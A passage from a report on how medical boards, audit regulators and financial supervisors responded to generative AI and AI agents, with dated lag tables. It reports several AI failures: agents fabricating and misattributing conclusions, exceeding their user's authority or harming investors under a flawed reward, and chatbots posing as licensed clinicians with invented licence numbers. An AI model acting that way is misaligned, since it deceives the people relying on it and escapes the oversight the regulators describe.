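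Parts of the policy were out of date when it was published. It gives the size of the largest language model as about 175 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. OpenAI's GPT-3 was that size in 2020, but Google had described a model three times as large in April 2022.

### What individual boards did

The policy is not binding. Law360 described it as effectively a road map for state boards, but few boards can be shown to have followed it.

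The Oregon Medical Board acted first, adopting a short statement, *Artificial/Augmented Intelligence* (2024), on 4 April 2024, 491 days after ChatGPT came out and four weeks before the FSMB's release. The board expects doctors to have basic AI literacy and holds them responsible for the care they provide. It is also unusually enthusiastic, predicting that AI "will undoubtedly advance the standard of care" and recommending that clinicians become "tech-fluent" to keep up, which hints that a doctor might one day be at fault for not using AI.

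The New Mexico Medical Board drew on the work of the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB). Its *Artificial Intelligence Policy* appeared on 8 November 2024, 709 days after ChatGPT's release, and links to the FSMB's policy. Much of its wording matches either that policy or Oregon's statement, including the description of AI as "a tool, or set of tools, residing on a spectrum". It omits Oregon's prediction about the standard of care.

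On 21 August 2025 the New Mexico Medical Board replaced this page of advice with a policy that has an enforcement section. Doctors must tell patients about the role and limits of any AI used in their care. Violations "of this policy" may lead to a reprimand, a fine, retraining, or the suspension or loss of a licence. The policy is better classed as advisory until the board disciplines someone under it, because the board cites an existing statute on unprofessional conduct as its power to punish, and a doctor could argue that only the statute binds. If the policy were classed as binding, as its wording suggests, New Mexico would have a response lag of 286 days and a total lag of 995 days.

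The closest thing to a survey of medical boards is a review of public minutes from 63 medical and osteopathic boards, going back to mid-2021. *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026*, an August 2026 slide presentation by an FSMB lawyer giving personal views, reports that AI had been on the agenda of 24 of them since 2023. The slides do not explain how the reviewer searched the minutes or what counted as an agenda item. One example, North Dakota's purchase of an AI tool for its own investigations, has nothing to do with how doctors use AI. Others are more relevant, such as a new committee in West Virginia and a standing subcommittee in New Mexico.

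A board would normally discuss a policy before adopting it, so probably no more than 24 of the 63 have one, and the true number may be far lower. The FSMB lawyer judged that most boards were only at the awareness stage. By contrast, about half of American jurisdictions had published AI guidance for lawyers by October 2026. In a national survey, 81% of physicians reported using AI by June 2026, so a lack of use by doctors can't explain the difference.

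### Other national and international bodies

The World Health Organization (WHO) responded quickly to chat models, calling in May 2023 for caution with large language models, including ChatGPT, in health care. In January 2024 it published full guidance on large multimodal models, which take in images or sound as well as text. The guidance is mainly for governments, developers and health services, and doctors cannot lose their licences for ignoring it.

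The AMA's delegates voted in June 2023 to study the benefits and unforeseen consequences of large language models. The association's principles on AI, published that November, included a section on generative AI.

Britain's General Medical Council, which licenses doctors there, relied on its general standards. A new edition, *Good medical practice*, came into force on 30 January 2024, the same day the Bar Council issued its guidance on ChatGPT to barristers. The standards are enforceable, but they set broad duties and have no specific rules for AI, so they do not count as recognition. In Australia, the Australian Health Practitioner Regulation Agency (Ahpra) and the national boards it supports published advice in August 2024 that practitioners remain accountable for care that involves AI. The advice also covers patient consent and software that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes.

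The FDA issued its final guidance on decision-support software in September 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and did not write it with chatbots in mind. In November 2024 the agency held a public meeting of outside advisers on devices that use generative AI. It revised the decision-support guidance in January 2026, relaxing its approach to some software that gives a doctor a single recommendation. FDA guidance is not legally binding, although the underlying device law is.

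| Body | Document or event | Date | Days since ChatGPT | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | Decision-support guidance | 28 September 2022 | −63 | Advisory; no mention of chat models |
| WHO | Call for caution | 16 May 2023 | 167 | Public statement |
| AMA | Vote to study language models | June 2023 | 183–212 | Public statement |
| AMA | AI principles | November 2023 | 336–365 | Advisory |
| WHO | Guidance on multimodal models | 18 January 2024 | 414 | Advisory |
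| General Medical Council | *Good medical practice* | 30 January 2024 | 426 | Binding; not specific to AI |
| Oregon Medical Board | Statement on AI | 4 April 2024 | 491 | Advisory |
| FSMB | Policy on AI | 2 May 2024 | 519 | Advisory |
| Ahpra | Advice to practitioners | August 2024 | 610–640 | Advisory |
| New Mexico Medical Board | First policy | 8 November 2024 | 709 | Advisory |
| FDA | Meeting on generative AI devices | 20 November 2024 | 721 | Public statement |
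| New Mexico Medical Board | Revised policy | 21 August 2025 | 995 | Advisory; claims disciplinary force |
| FDA | Revised decision-support guidance | 6 January 2026 | 1,133 | Advisory |

The bodies with the least power over doctors generally responded fastest. This may be partly because the WHO and the AMA can publish an opinion without worrying about how a disciplinary panel will use it.

### AI that acts without a doctor

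The FSMB's policy, the Cures Act exemption and most of the advice in the table assume that a doctor reviews what the software produces. That assumption fails when an agent renews a prescription or changes a dose without review. The FSMB lawyer sorts medical AI into administrative tools, decision support and autonomous systems, and says the existing analysis "starts to strain" only with autonomous systems. A board has authority over the doctor whose practice uses the agent, but whether it has authority over the agent itself depends on the state's statute.

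The 2024 policy refers twice to AI systems becoming "more autonomous" and says little else about them. A doctor would not learn from it how to supervise an agent, so it is hard to treat it as recognition. FSMB's *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* (2026), dated 19 May 2026, does name agentic AI. The new group is to write a comprehensive report, with recommendations or model guidelines for boards, and to concentrate on tools that perform clinical functions with little or no direct supervision by a physician. Its tasks are to:

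- assess existing law, research on safety and the 2024 policy
- examine business models such as AI services sold directly to patients
- identify gaps in regulation, including agents that may be practising medicine
- recommend good practice on consent, documentation, oversight and the standard of care for AI tools

The announcement did not include a timetable. By August, the FSMB planned to hold a symposium in the autumn and report to its delegates in April 2027, according to the FSMB lawyer.

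The FSMB's delegates had met only weeks before the announcement, and probably did not adopt a policy on agents. The FSMB lists three policies adopted in May 2026, from its ethics committee, a workgroup on clinical decision making and another on trends in prescribing and dispensing. The decision-making report deals with pressure on doctors from employers, investors and insurers, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy's commentary, *FSMB Sharpens Regulator Focus on Corporate Influence*. The prescribing report could touch on automated renewals, but when the FSMB announced its workgroup later that month, it described the effort as building on the 2024 policy and mentioned no newer guidance on AI.

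| Response to agents | Date | Days since computer use | Days since ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA clearance of UpDoc | December 2025 | 405–435 | 137–167 |
| FSMB workgroup announced | 19 May 2026 | 574 | 306 |
| AMA policy on autonomous AI | June 2026 | 587–616 | 319–348 |
| AMA framework for agents | Reported 13 October 2026 | 721 | 453 |

UpDoc adjusts insulin doses, orders laboratory tests and contacts patients between visits, within limits that a clinician sets. The FSMB lawyer lists it as the first AI agent the FDA has cleared. The FDA could act on this agent because its maker intended a medical use and applied for clearance. But a clearance covers only one product, so it gives doctors no guidance on the general-purpose agents that arrived in 2024 and 2025.

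The AMA has taken several positions on agents, none of them binding. At its June 2026 meeting, it opposed autonomous or semi-autonomous systems substituting for physicians, according to Fierce Healthcare's *From Medicaid work requirement exemptions to AI safeguards in coverage*. The Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* lists conditions that include transparent, auditable data on a tool's safety and efficacy. In October, the AMA issued a framework that requires an agent to earn clinical authority through evidence, according to Bruce (2026) in *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*. Another policy, covered in the AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?*, rules out licensing an AI as a doctor.

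In mid-2024, a committee of the Washington Medical Commission, the state's medical board, recommended sending a draft AI policy to the state's health secretary for review. In August 2026 the commission was considering two more documents, one declaring that AI cannot hold a medical licence and the other that AI can inform care but cannot diagnose, treat or prescribe on its own. Both kinds of document are advisory under Washington law.

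The AMA backed the statement on licensing but objected to the part of the other draft that would make the doctor fully responsible for any harm an AI tool causes, even if the tool malfunctioned or the doctor's employer required its use. In a letter described in the AMA's *Aug 28 2026 State Advocacy Update* (2026), chief executive John Whyte argued that the draft would treat AI differently from every other medical product and lead doctors to avoid it. The AMA wants accountability to fall on whoever is best placed to know a tool's risks and prevent the harm.

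That is a sensible principle, but while a medical board can excuse a doctor who had no way of knowing about a flaw, it usually can't discipline a developer who knew about it. The FSMB's 2024 policy similarly puts the burden on the doctor. Shifting that burden to developers or hospitals would generally require another regulator or a new statute.

### Statutes that came before the boards

By the end of 2025 several legislatures had passed laws on AI in patient communication, diagnosis or therapy. The laws in the table differ in who must follow them.

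| Law | Main requirement | Who it binds | Approved | Days since ChatGPT | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah SB 149 | Disclose generative AI when providing licensed services | Licensed professionals | 13 March 2024 | 469 | 1 May 2024 |
| California AB 3030 | Label AI-written clinical messages to patients | Clinics, hospitals and doctors' offices | 28 September 2024 | 668 | 1 January 2025 |
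| Utah HB 452 | Disclosure and privacy rules for mental health chatbots | Chatbot suppliers | 25 March 2025 | 846 | 7 May 2025 |
| Nevada AB 406 | No AI offered as mental health care | AI providers and therapists | 5 June 2025 | 918 | 1 July 2025 |
| Texas SB 1188 | Review AI-created records; tell patients about AI in diagnosis | Health practitioners | 20 June 2025 | 933 | 1 September 2025 |
| Illinois HB 1806 | No therapy by AI alone | Companies and therapists | 1 August 2025 | 975 | 1 August 2025 |
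| California AB 489 | No AI that implies it holds a health care licence | Developers and deployers | 11 October 2025 | 1,046 | 1 January 2026 |

Utah's first law came before both Oregon's statement and the FSMB's policy. It sets T2 for Utah's doctors at 13 March 2024, a total lag of 469 days. A year later, legislators narrowed the law's disclosure duty so that professionals had to disclose unprompted only in higher-risk interactions.

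California's governor approved AB 3030 after 668 days, less than half the 1,400 days that the state's act on lawyers took, but AB 3030 is a much narrower law. It requires clinical messages produced by generative AI to include a notice and instructions for reaching a human. Messages that a licensed provider has read and reviewed are exempt, as are messages about appointments or bills. The state's medical boards can act against a doctor who breaks the rule.

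One reason for the early statutes is that medical boards get their powers from legislatures, while state supreme courts generally govern lawyers and may resent interference. Another is that a board cannot order a software company to label its chatbot, and has no licence to revoke when an app offers therapy without a therapist. The FSMB had also told boards that existing duties were largely sufficient, so they had little reason to write their own rules.

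The therapy laws extend AI regulation beyond doctors. Illinois lets licensed therapists use AI for administrative and supporting work but forbids it to make therapeutic decisions independently, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. The act's definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians, so it does not provide a T2 for them. California's AB 489 gives health licensing boards power over developers, but only where a product falsely suggests that it has a licence. Without waiting for such a law, Pennsylvania sued the chatbot company Character.AI in May 2026 over companion bots that posed as licensed clinicians. The FSMB lawyer notes that bots in the state's tests made up Pennsylvania licence numbers on request.

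States continued to set different rules in 2026 on chatbot disclosure, mental health and the software that drafts consultation notes (Horowitz, *States are writing their own playbook*, 2026). By June 2026 Delaware, Kansas, Texas and Utah had enacted "sandboxes" for medical AI, which let a company test a product under relaxed requirements and state supervision, and seven more states had bills pending. A sandbox law is binding but should not count as T2, because it can suspend the rules a medical board would otherwise enforce. It can also let another body make the decision instead of the board. Utah's AI office went ahead with a trial of automated prescription renewals that the state's medical board wanted suspended, according to Public Citizen's *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026).

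## The dated record for accountants and auditors

Accountants' regulators wrote about generative AI later than the regulators of lawyers and doctors. The earliest official paper on its use in audits seems to be one that staff of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) published on 22 July 2024, 600 days after ChatGPT's release. The State Bar of California and the Federation of State Medical Boards had already advised their professions. None of the main accounting regulators has issued a binding rule on generative AI, with the possible exception of an international ethics code that came out 132 days after ChatGPT, though its drafters had started work before the release.

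### Who regulates accountants

An audit is an independent check of an organisation's accounts. In the United States, the PCAOB oversees audits of public companies. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), a professional association, writes the standards for most other audits and a code of conduct. The AICPA can expel a member, but only a state board of accountancy can take away a licence. In Britain, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) sets auditing standards, inspects the auditors of large and listed companies, and can fine them. The main British and Irish accountancy bodies issue joint statements through a committee called the CCAB.

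The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) maintains a code of ethics, and the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes auditing standards. Neither board can punish anyone, and national bodies adopt their texts separately, so the same text becomes binding on different dates in different countries. South Africa's version of the IESBA's technology revisions, IRBA's *Final Pronouncement* (2023), dates from November 2023. Members of the Scottish institute became subject to the same revisions on 1 January 2025, according to Chartered Accountants Worldwide's *Technology does not break the Code. But it does test it*.

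| Body | Document | Date | Days since ChatGPT | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IESBA | Paper on AI and the code | March 2022 | −274 to −244 | Advisory; before chat models |
| IESBA | Technology revisions to the code | 11 April 2023 | 132 | Binding where adopted; not specific to AI |
| PCAOB | Amendments on technology-assisted analysis | 12 June 2024 | 560 | Binding; not aimed at AI |
| PCAOB | Staff Spotlight on generative AI | 22 July 2024 | 600 | Staff observations |
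| FRC | *AI in audit* and a review of six firms | 26 June 2025 | 939 | Advisory |
| IAASB | Feedback from roundtables | February 2026 | 1,159–1,186 | Public statement |
| FRC | Guidance on generative and agentic AI | 30 March 2026 | 1,216 | Advisory |
| CCAB | Draft statement on AI | June 2026 | 1,279–1,308 | Draft; advisory |
| IESBA | Staff paper on emerging technologies | 15 July 2026 | 1,323 | Advisory |

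The FRC's file for *AI in audit* is dated 24 June 2025, but Bloomberg Tax's *UK Accounting Firms Get First Guidance on Using AI in Audits* (2025) gives the release date as 26 June.

The AICPA has no row because it has relied on standards that predate ChatGPT. In a guide for CalCPA, California's society of CPAs, Svetlana Gadzhieva writes that private-company audits have no separate AI auditing standard. Auditors apply the AICPA's existing standards on evidence and documentation, and its rule on confidential client information. The Auditing Standards Board was only considering guidance on generative and agentic AI, according to Accounting Today's *AICPA Auditing Standards Board plans future projects*.

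How long state boards of accountancy take to respond to AI is unknown, because nobody seems to have compiled their statements on it. Vaquill and NetForLawyers have done this for bar associations. Many boards already require CPAs to follow the AICPA's standards, so a board could discipline a CPA for using AI carelessly without publishing anything new.

### Whether the ethics code anticipated generative AI

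The IESBA put its technology revisions out for consultation in February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT's release, and issued the final text in April 2023 (IESBA, 2023). Measured from ChatGPT's release, the recognition lag would be 132 days to the final text, or about minus nine months to the draft. Either figure would make accountants' ethics rules the fastest case among the three professions, if the revisions count as a response to generative AI.

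The revised code doesn't count as recognition, because a document must name a capability, or describe it recognisably, to qualify. The code requires accountants to decide whether a technology's output is fit for the purpose before they use it, and to protect confidential information for as long as they hold it. It also warns against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output even when there is reason to doubt it. These provisions cover an accountant who asks a chatbot how to treat a lease and copies the answer into a client's accounts, but they would also cover one who relies on a faulty spreadsheet. Chartered Accountants Ireland describes the revisions as applying to "any technology", and IESBA (2026) called them principle-based and technology-neutral in a June 2026 presentation.

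The IESBA published a paper in March 2022 on how its code applied to AI, and a longer report the same year that also covered blockchain and cloud computing, according to Strategic Finance. In accounting, AI then mostly meant software that sorted transactions or flagged odd ones. This work may be why the board had a usable text ready so soon after ChatGPT, but it is weak evidence that the board foresaw a program that could write a persuasive memo citing a nonexistent accounting standard.

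The IESBA's later plans also suggest that general duties were not enough. Chartered Accountants Worldwide reports that the board intends no further changes to the code for now, but planned a separate guide to AI for the last quarter of 2026, between 1,401 and 1,492 days after ChatGPT's release. In July, IESBA (2026) released a general paper on emerging technologies and confirmed that the next one would be about AI. The code applies to generative AI, although it was not written with that technology in mind. Accountants had enforceable duties early, at least in countries that adopted the revisions promptly, but had to wait years for the board to explain how those duties applied to language models.

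### Staff papers and formal standards

PCAOB staff can publish observations without formal consultation. They wrote the Spotlight in the table, *Staff Update on Outreach Activities* (2024), after speaking to several audit firms and companies in "recent months", and labelled it as neither a rule nor a statement of the board. A standard requires formal consultation, and firms then get time to prepare.

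| Text | Research or consultation | From final text to effect |
|---|---|---|
| PCAOB Spotlight | A few months | No legal effect |
| FRC review of six firms | About 14 months | No legal effect |
| PCAOB amendments | About 12 months | About 18 months |
| IESBA revisions | About 14 months | About 20 months |

The count for the two standards starts at the published proposal, excluding earlier drafting. Consultation took no longer than the FRC's review, which was purely informational. Much of the extra delay came after the final text, while firms prepared to comply. That period can be short. For example, the PCAOB adopted amendments to its quality-control standard on 9 September 2026, the Securities and Exchange Commission approved them 54 days later, and they take effect on 15 December.

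The PCAOB's 2024 amendments would be a poor choice for T2 because, as the board explained in its adopting notice (Federal Register, 2024), they did not address matters specific to AI. They concern technology-assisted analysis, in which software tests or sorts large sets of electronic records. Auditors must investigate the items the software picks out and evaluate the reliability of electronic information they receive from the client. The amendments apply to audits of fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, according to King & Spalding's *PCAOB Staff Issues Guidance on Evaluating the Reliability of External Information* (2025).

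The PCAOB still has no AI guidance. Procedure can't explain the delay, because staff guidance needs no formal consultation. The regulator's technology working group recommended such guidance in May 2024. The PCAOB did not release the group's report until 3 September 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Task Force Calls on Audit Regulator to Champion AI Adoption* (2025). Two months later, board member Christina Ho said that the regulator had fallen behind and that firms needed principles for validating AI models and documenting their use, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025).

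New leaders then dropped all of the PCAOB's pending projects except technology research, Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Sets Fresh Priorities, Scraps Biden-Era Projects* (2026) reported in May. The board revised its agenda again on 30 September 2026, 800 days after the Spotlight. In November, the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* still listed staff plans to develop guidance on "super intelligence", the term that a September executive order told federal agencies to use for AI.

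Audit firms may have reduced the pressure on the PCAOB to act when they told its staff in 2024 that existing standards were no obstacle to using generative AI. Gadzhieva points out that the PCAOB has never formally confirmed this reading, so a firm that relies on it takes a risk.

### What inspectors found

The best evidence about firms' practice comes from FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025), which covers Britain's six largest audit firms. The FRC looked at how they approve, maintain and monitor automated tools, including but not limited to AI. Among the six:

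- none formally measured what the tools did to audit quality
- one reported how often teams used certain key tools, against targets
- two recorded a tool's limitations or restrictions on the form that certified it
- two made the people responsible for tools confirm each year whether anything important had changed
- one required recertification at least every three years

Firms that monitored tools at all mostly counted how many audit teams used the popular ones, typically to manage software licences. The FRC may well be right that AI could significantly improve audits, but in 2024 the largest firms had no formal measurements to test this.

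The firms made little use of generative AI. Some had deployed chatbots and other productivity tools, but not to assess risks or gather audit evidence. The firms acknowledged that their certification processes might miss risks specific to AI and were planning changes. The findings were already old when the FRC published them, because they were based on answers to questions it had sent in April 2024, six months before Anthropic released computer use.

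The PCAOB's Spotlight gives a similar account of American firms in 2024 but doesn't count them. PCAOB staff spoke mainly to large firms, which together audit companies that make up most of the American stock market's value. Firms used generative AI mostly for administrative work and research, such as drafting memos and searching their own accounting guidance. Some firms banned it from audit procedures.

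There is little evidence of failures. Gadzhieva writes that recent PCAOB inspection reports describe AI-related deficiencies, mainly in the testing of journal entries, the individual records in a company's books. Firms had used AI to find anomalies without documenting how they calibrated it, what data it used or how they dealt with false alarms. The claim is plausible, since PCAOB staff made technology an inspection priority for 2025, but Gadzhieva doesn't name any of the reports.

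The FRC, the British regulator, stated in *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) that the guidance was not a response to any quality deficiencies it had identified. Auditors have had no public equivalent of *Mata v. Avianca*, but few outsiders see audit files.

### What an auditor must document

The binding requirement predates generative AI. Under the AICPA's documentation standard, an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit must be able to understand from the file what the team did and why it reached its conclusions. Gadzhieva warns that just noting the use of an AI tool does not meet this requirement.

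The FRC has explained in more detail what it expects under the equivalent British standards. FRC's *AI in audit* (2025) is not prescriptive, and inspectors still judge firms only against the standards themselves. When an AI tool helps to assess risk or supplies evidence, the audit file should normally contain:

- a short description of the tool, its purpose and its version
- any settings the team changed, and the data or prompts it entered
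- the reasons for thinking the tool suitable, including checks that the input was complete and accurate
- evidence that the firm had approved the tool
- an account of how the team used the output to reach a judgement or plan further work

The firm can keep the rest centrally, such as how it chose and tested the model and what training it gives staff. It must also be able to explain the tool's behaviour in as much depth as its use requires. For neural networks, the FRC accepts approximate explanations produced after the fact. This is more realistic than the Federation of State Medical Boards' demand that doctors interpret a "black box".

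A team can document less if it checks everything a language model finds against the cited sources, because the evidence then comes from the sources. Tools that supply no evidence, such as a chatbot that answers questions about the firm's methods, may not need to be recorded on the file.

The FRC illustrates the reasoning it wants auditors to record with the example of a tool that flags unusual journal entries. The tool flags some entries because their values are rare for entries with that description. The auditors find the values correct, which suggests that the entries the tool did not flag may be the unusual ones. They investigate those too and find genuine transactions with the wrong description. The auditors must record in the file why they concluded that none was fraudulent and that the labelling error was not more widespread.

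### Guidance on agents

The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) came out 524 days after the release of computer use and 256 days after the release of ChatGPT agent. The FRC calls it the first guidance of its kind from any audit regulator. It developed the guidance with a working group that included eight audit firms, according to the FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet*, and published it while agents were still rare in audits.

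In the agents the FRC describes, one language model typically acts as the orchestrator, which interprets the auditor's goal, plans the work and combines the results from other components. It may leave out part of the goal, or invent a conclusion and attribute it to another component. It may also drift from its instructions as the system compresses earlier text to fit the model's working memory. Small errors can grow as components pass work to each other.

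A sound result from an AI tool can still lead to a bad audit. In one of the FRC's examples, a tool finds and summarises the leases in a set of contracts, but an auditor mistakes this for a summary of the whole contracts and misses other obligations that belong in the accounts. A firm's methodology may also permit a use of AI that breaches auditing standards even when the output is correct.

To reduce these risks, the FRC advises firms to certify each tool for a particular use. Testing matters more than usual because firms can rarely inspect a model's training data. For agents, the FRC also advises firms to consider control points, where a person reviews intermediate work or authorises the next action. It leaves the number and position of these points to professional judgement.

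The FRC does not require firms to check every AI output. A firm may accept a higher risk of faulty output if the procedure as a whole still lowers the risk of a wrong audit opinion by more than the alternatives would. California, by contrast, requires lawyers to verify every citation. The difference is defensible because an audit offers reasonable rather than absolute assurance, and auditors have long relied on samples. But a firm can only judge whether the higher risk is justified if it knows how much a tool improves its audits, and in 2024 the six largest firms had no formal way of measuring that.

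In Britain and Ireland, CCAB's *Draft Statement to the Profession on Use of AI* (2026) would extend ethical guidance on agents to accountants outside audit, including those in tax and finance. The international boards have not gone as far. IAASB's *Technology Quality Management Roundtables Feedback* (2026) notes that agents are expected to coordinate more audit work, and concludes that the standards "remain resilient" but need practical explanation. IESBA's technology experts are tracking agents, but the board has not yet issued guidance on them.

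In the United States, neither the PCAOB nor the AICPA's standard-setters had told auditors how to supervise an AI agent by November 2026, more than two years after computer use became available. The AICPA was considering the subject. The PCAOB's planned guidance may cover agents, but its agenda does not mention them.

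## The dated record for securities firms, banks and insurers

FINRA, the regulator of American brokerage firms, gave them their first official discussion of AI agents on 9 December 2025, 413 days after Anthropic released computer use. American auditors had not yet received one. By then, most large financial regulators had also responded to chat models, usually within about two years of ChatGPT's release and almost always without a binding rule. But financial supervisors often raise a subject with firms privately before they publish anything, so their public dates can make them look slower than they were.

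### FINRA on chat models

FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 24-09* (2024) appeared on 27 June 2024, 575 days after ChatGPT's release. It is advisory guidance in the plainest form, since FINRA states that the notice creates no new requirements and no new interpretations of old ones. FINRA describes its rules as technology-neutral and explains how some of them apply:

- A firm should evaluate a generative AI tool before deploying it and make sure it can still comply with the rules.
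- If the firm uses the tool to supervise staff, for example to review their emails, its procedures should cover data privacy, the model's accuracy and how the firm manages the risks of relying on it.
- The same rules apply to AI features inside products bought from other companies.
- Messages to the public must meet the same standards whether a person or a program wrote them.

A firm that finds the rules ambiguous can ask FINRA for an interpretation. FINRA also invited suggestions for modernising the rules themselves.

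FINRA's recognition lag was shorter than 575 days. Its annual oversight report of January 2024 discussed the promise and risks of generative AI and listed some of the obligations the technology could affect. That report came 397 to 427 days after ChatGPT's release, about five or six months before the notice. In May 2024, FINRA answered questions about supervising chatbots and using AI to write to customers.

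Even the notice came early relative to firms' reported use of generative AI. By December 2026, a quarter of FINRA's member firms had reported using it, twice the share of a year before, according to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026). If the lag were counted from when a quarter of firms reported using it, FINRA would have responded more than a year early. The true share is probably higher, because employees can use a chatbot without their firm knowing or reporting it.

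### FINRA on agents

FINRA first discussed the risks of AI agents in its report of 9 December 2025, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). The report came 145 days after the release of ChatGPT agent. Its chapter on generative AI, FINRA's *GenAI*, warns that an agent may exceed the authority its user intended, mishandle sensitive data or lack the knowledge that specialised work requires. Its multi-step reasoning may also be hard to audit. An agent trained with a badly designed reward function, the measure of success it learns to maximise, may make decisions that harm investors.

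FINRA suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems and data, where to involve a person, how to track the agent's actions and how to restrict them. A compliance officer would learn what to worry about from the chapter, but FINRA does not say which controls it would regard as adequate.

FINRA's publishing calendar affects this lag. FINRA issues the report once a year, and the previous edition came out in January 2025, before ChatGPT agent existed. FINRA brought the 2026 edition forward because firms found the report valuable for planning their compliance work. A January release would have made the lag several weeks longer.

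FINRA's next document was a post by Greg Ruppert, the executive in charge of its regulatory operations, which InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026) dates to 27 January 2026. Ruppert, in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, describes six kinds of agent that firms were beginning to explore:

- agents that converse with users and carry out their requests
- software developers' agents, which write and test code
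- fraud detection agents
- agents that watch for market manipulation and money laundering
- agents that run routine business processes
- agents that devise trading strategies and execute trades

The post creates no new requirements. Ruppert asks firms to tell FINRA about their plans for agents and says their answers will inform future guidance.

The 2027 oversight report, published on 7 December 2026, gave more specific advice. Almazora reports that FINRA now suggests giving agents narrow access to a firm's systems, keeping detailed activity logs and establishing clear authority to shut an agent down. FINRA also suggests keeping agents out of systems for trading, payments and account changes. A firm with one of the trading agents in Ruppert's list would depart from that suggestion, though doing so would break no rule.

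### Other securities and banking regulators

The table lists seven other regulators' main public responses to chat models. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees American futures and swaps markets. New York's Department of Financial Services supervises banks and insurers in that state. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) and the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) supervise banks, and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) coordinates the EU's national securities regulators.

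| Regulator | Date | Days since ChatGPT | Content | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC | 26 July 2023 | 238 | Conflicts of interest in firms' use of predictive tools and AI | Proposed rule, since withdrawn |
| FCA (UK) | 22 April 2024 | 509 | How existing rules fit the government's AI principles | Advisory |
| ESMA | 30 May 2024 | 547 | Investor protection duties when firms use AI with retail clients | Advisory |
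| MAS | July 2024 | 579–609 | Cyber risks from generative AI, and ways to reduce them | Advisory |
| HKMA | 19 August 2024 | 628 | Consumer protection when banks use generative AI | Advisory |
| New York | 16 October 2024 | 686 | Meeting the state's cybersecurity rules as criminals adopt AI | Advisory |
| CFTC | 5 December 2024 | 736 | Existing duties of exchanges, clearing houses and brokers that use AI | Staff advisory |

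Some of these bodies had made weaker statements earlier. In January 2024, for example, the CFTC asked for public comments on AI in its markets and warned investors about fraudulent trading bots. The documents also address different problems. New York's letter is mostly about attacks on firms, such as those using faked voices and video, while the HKMA told banks to keep a person involved in the early use of customer-facing AI tools. ESMA mentioned the risk of staff using ChatGPT without their managers' approval.

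The SEC responded fastest and was the only regulator to begin with a proposed rule. Debevoise's *FINRA Issues Brief Reminder on Managing Generative AI Risk in Supervisory Tools* (2024) contrasts this "early foray" with FINRA's more traditional approach of surveys, white papers, observations from examinations and guidance on existing rules. The SEC also punished misconduct involving AI under existing rules. In March 2024, 474 days after ChatGPT's release, two investment advisers agreed to pay a total of $400,000 for false claims about their use of AI. The case concerned false advertising, so it gave other advisers little guidance on how to use a language model.

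In October 2026, the head of the SEC's investment management division told advisers not to wait for detailed AI guidance, which they still did not have, according to The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026). Two days after that article appeared, the SEC published its examination priorities for the coming year. According to Almazora's *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* (2026), the priorities use the government's new term for AI, "super intelligence", and examiners will check firms' defences against attacks that use AI.

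For agents, the order is different:

| Response to agents | Date | Days since computer use | Days since ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAS draft guidelines on AI risk | 13 November 2025 | 387 | 119 |
| FINRA's 2026 oversight report | 9 December 2025 | 413 | 145 |
| FCA official's remarks | Reported 17 December 2025 | 421 | 153 |
| FINRA post on agents | 27 January 2026 | 462 | 194 |
| FCA's approach to agents | 24 November 2026 | 763 | 495 |
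| FINRA's 2027 oversight report | 7 December 2026 | 776 | 508 |

The MAS draft covers all kinds of AI, including newer developments such as agents. MAS guidelines are not legally binding, but failing to follow them can count against a firm when MAS assesses its risks.

### Britain's long wait for practical advice

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how British financial firms treat customers and behave in markets. Goodwin (2024) dates its first response to 22 April 2024. That document, the *AI Update*, contains little new material. Most of it matches existing rules to the government's five principles for AI. Under fairness, for example, the FCA lists the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers. The FCA also calls itself "technology-agnostic" and says that many AI risks are not unique to AI.

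The FCA published a discussion paper on AI in October 2022, weeks before ChatGPT's release, and the 2024 update largely continues that work. The update mentions generative AI when describing joint research with the competition authority but contains no separate advice for firms on chatbots, so it only just counts as recognition of chat models.

Firms supported the decision not to write special AI rules but struggled to work out how existing rules applied in new situations, according to a commentary by the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). In January 2026, a committee of MPs recommended that the FCA publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of the year. That month the FCA also launched its *Review into the long-term impact of AI on retail financial services*, led by Sheldon Mills, and sought views from firms, consumer groups and academics until 24 February.

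Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review* (2026) dates Mills's report to 6 July. The report's seven recommendations left the Consumer Duty and the rules on senior managers' responsibility unchanged, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*. The FCA was to review the limits of what it regulates within three to six months and publish examples of good and poor practice later in the year.

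The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, met the MPs' deadline. Its examples come from supervision, talks with industry and the FCA's own testing programmes for AI products. They concern consumer protection, especially for vulnerable customers, as well as governance and firms' ability to keep services running. The examples came 1,419 days after ChatGPT's release and 910 days after the AI Update. Measuring the lag only to the first document would leave out this second delay.

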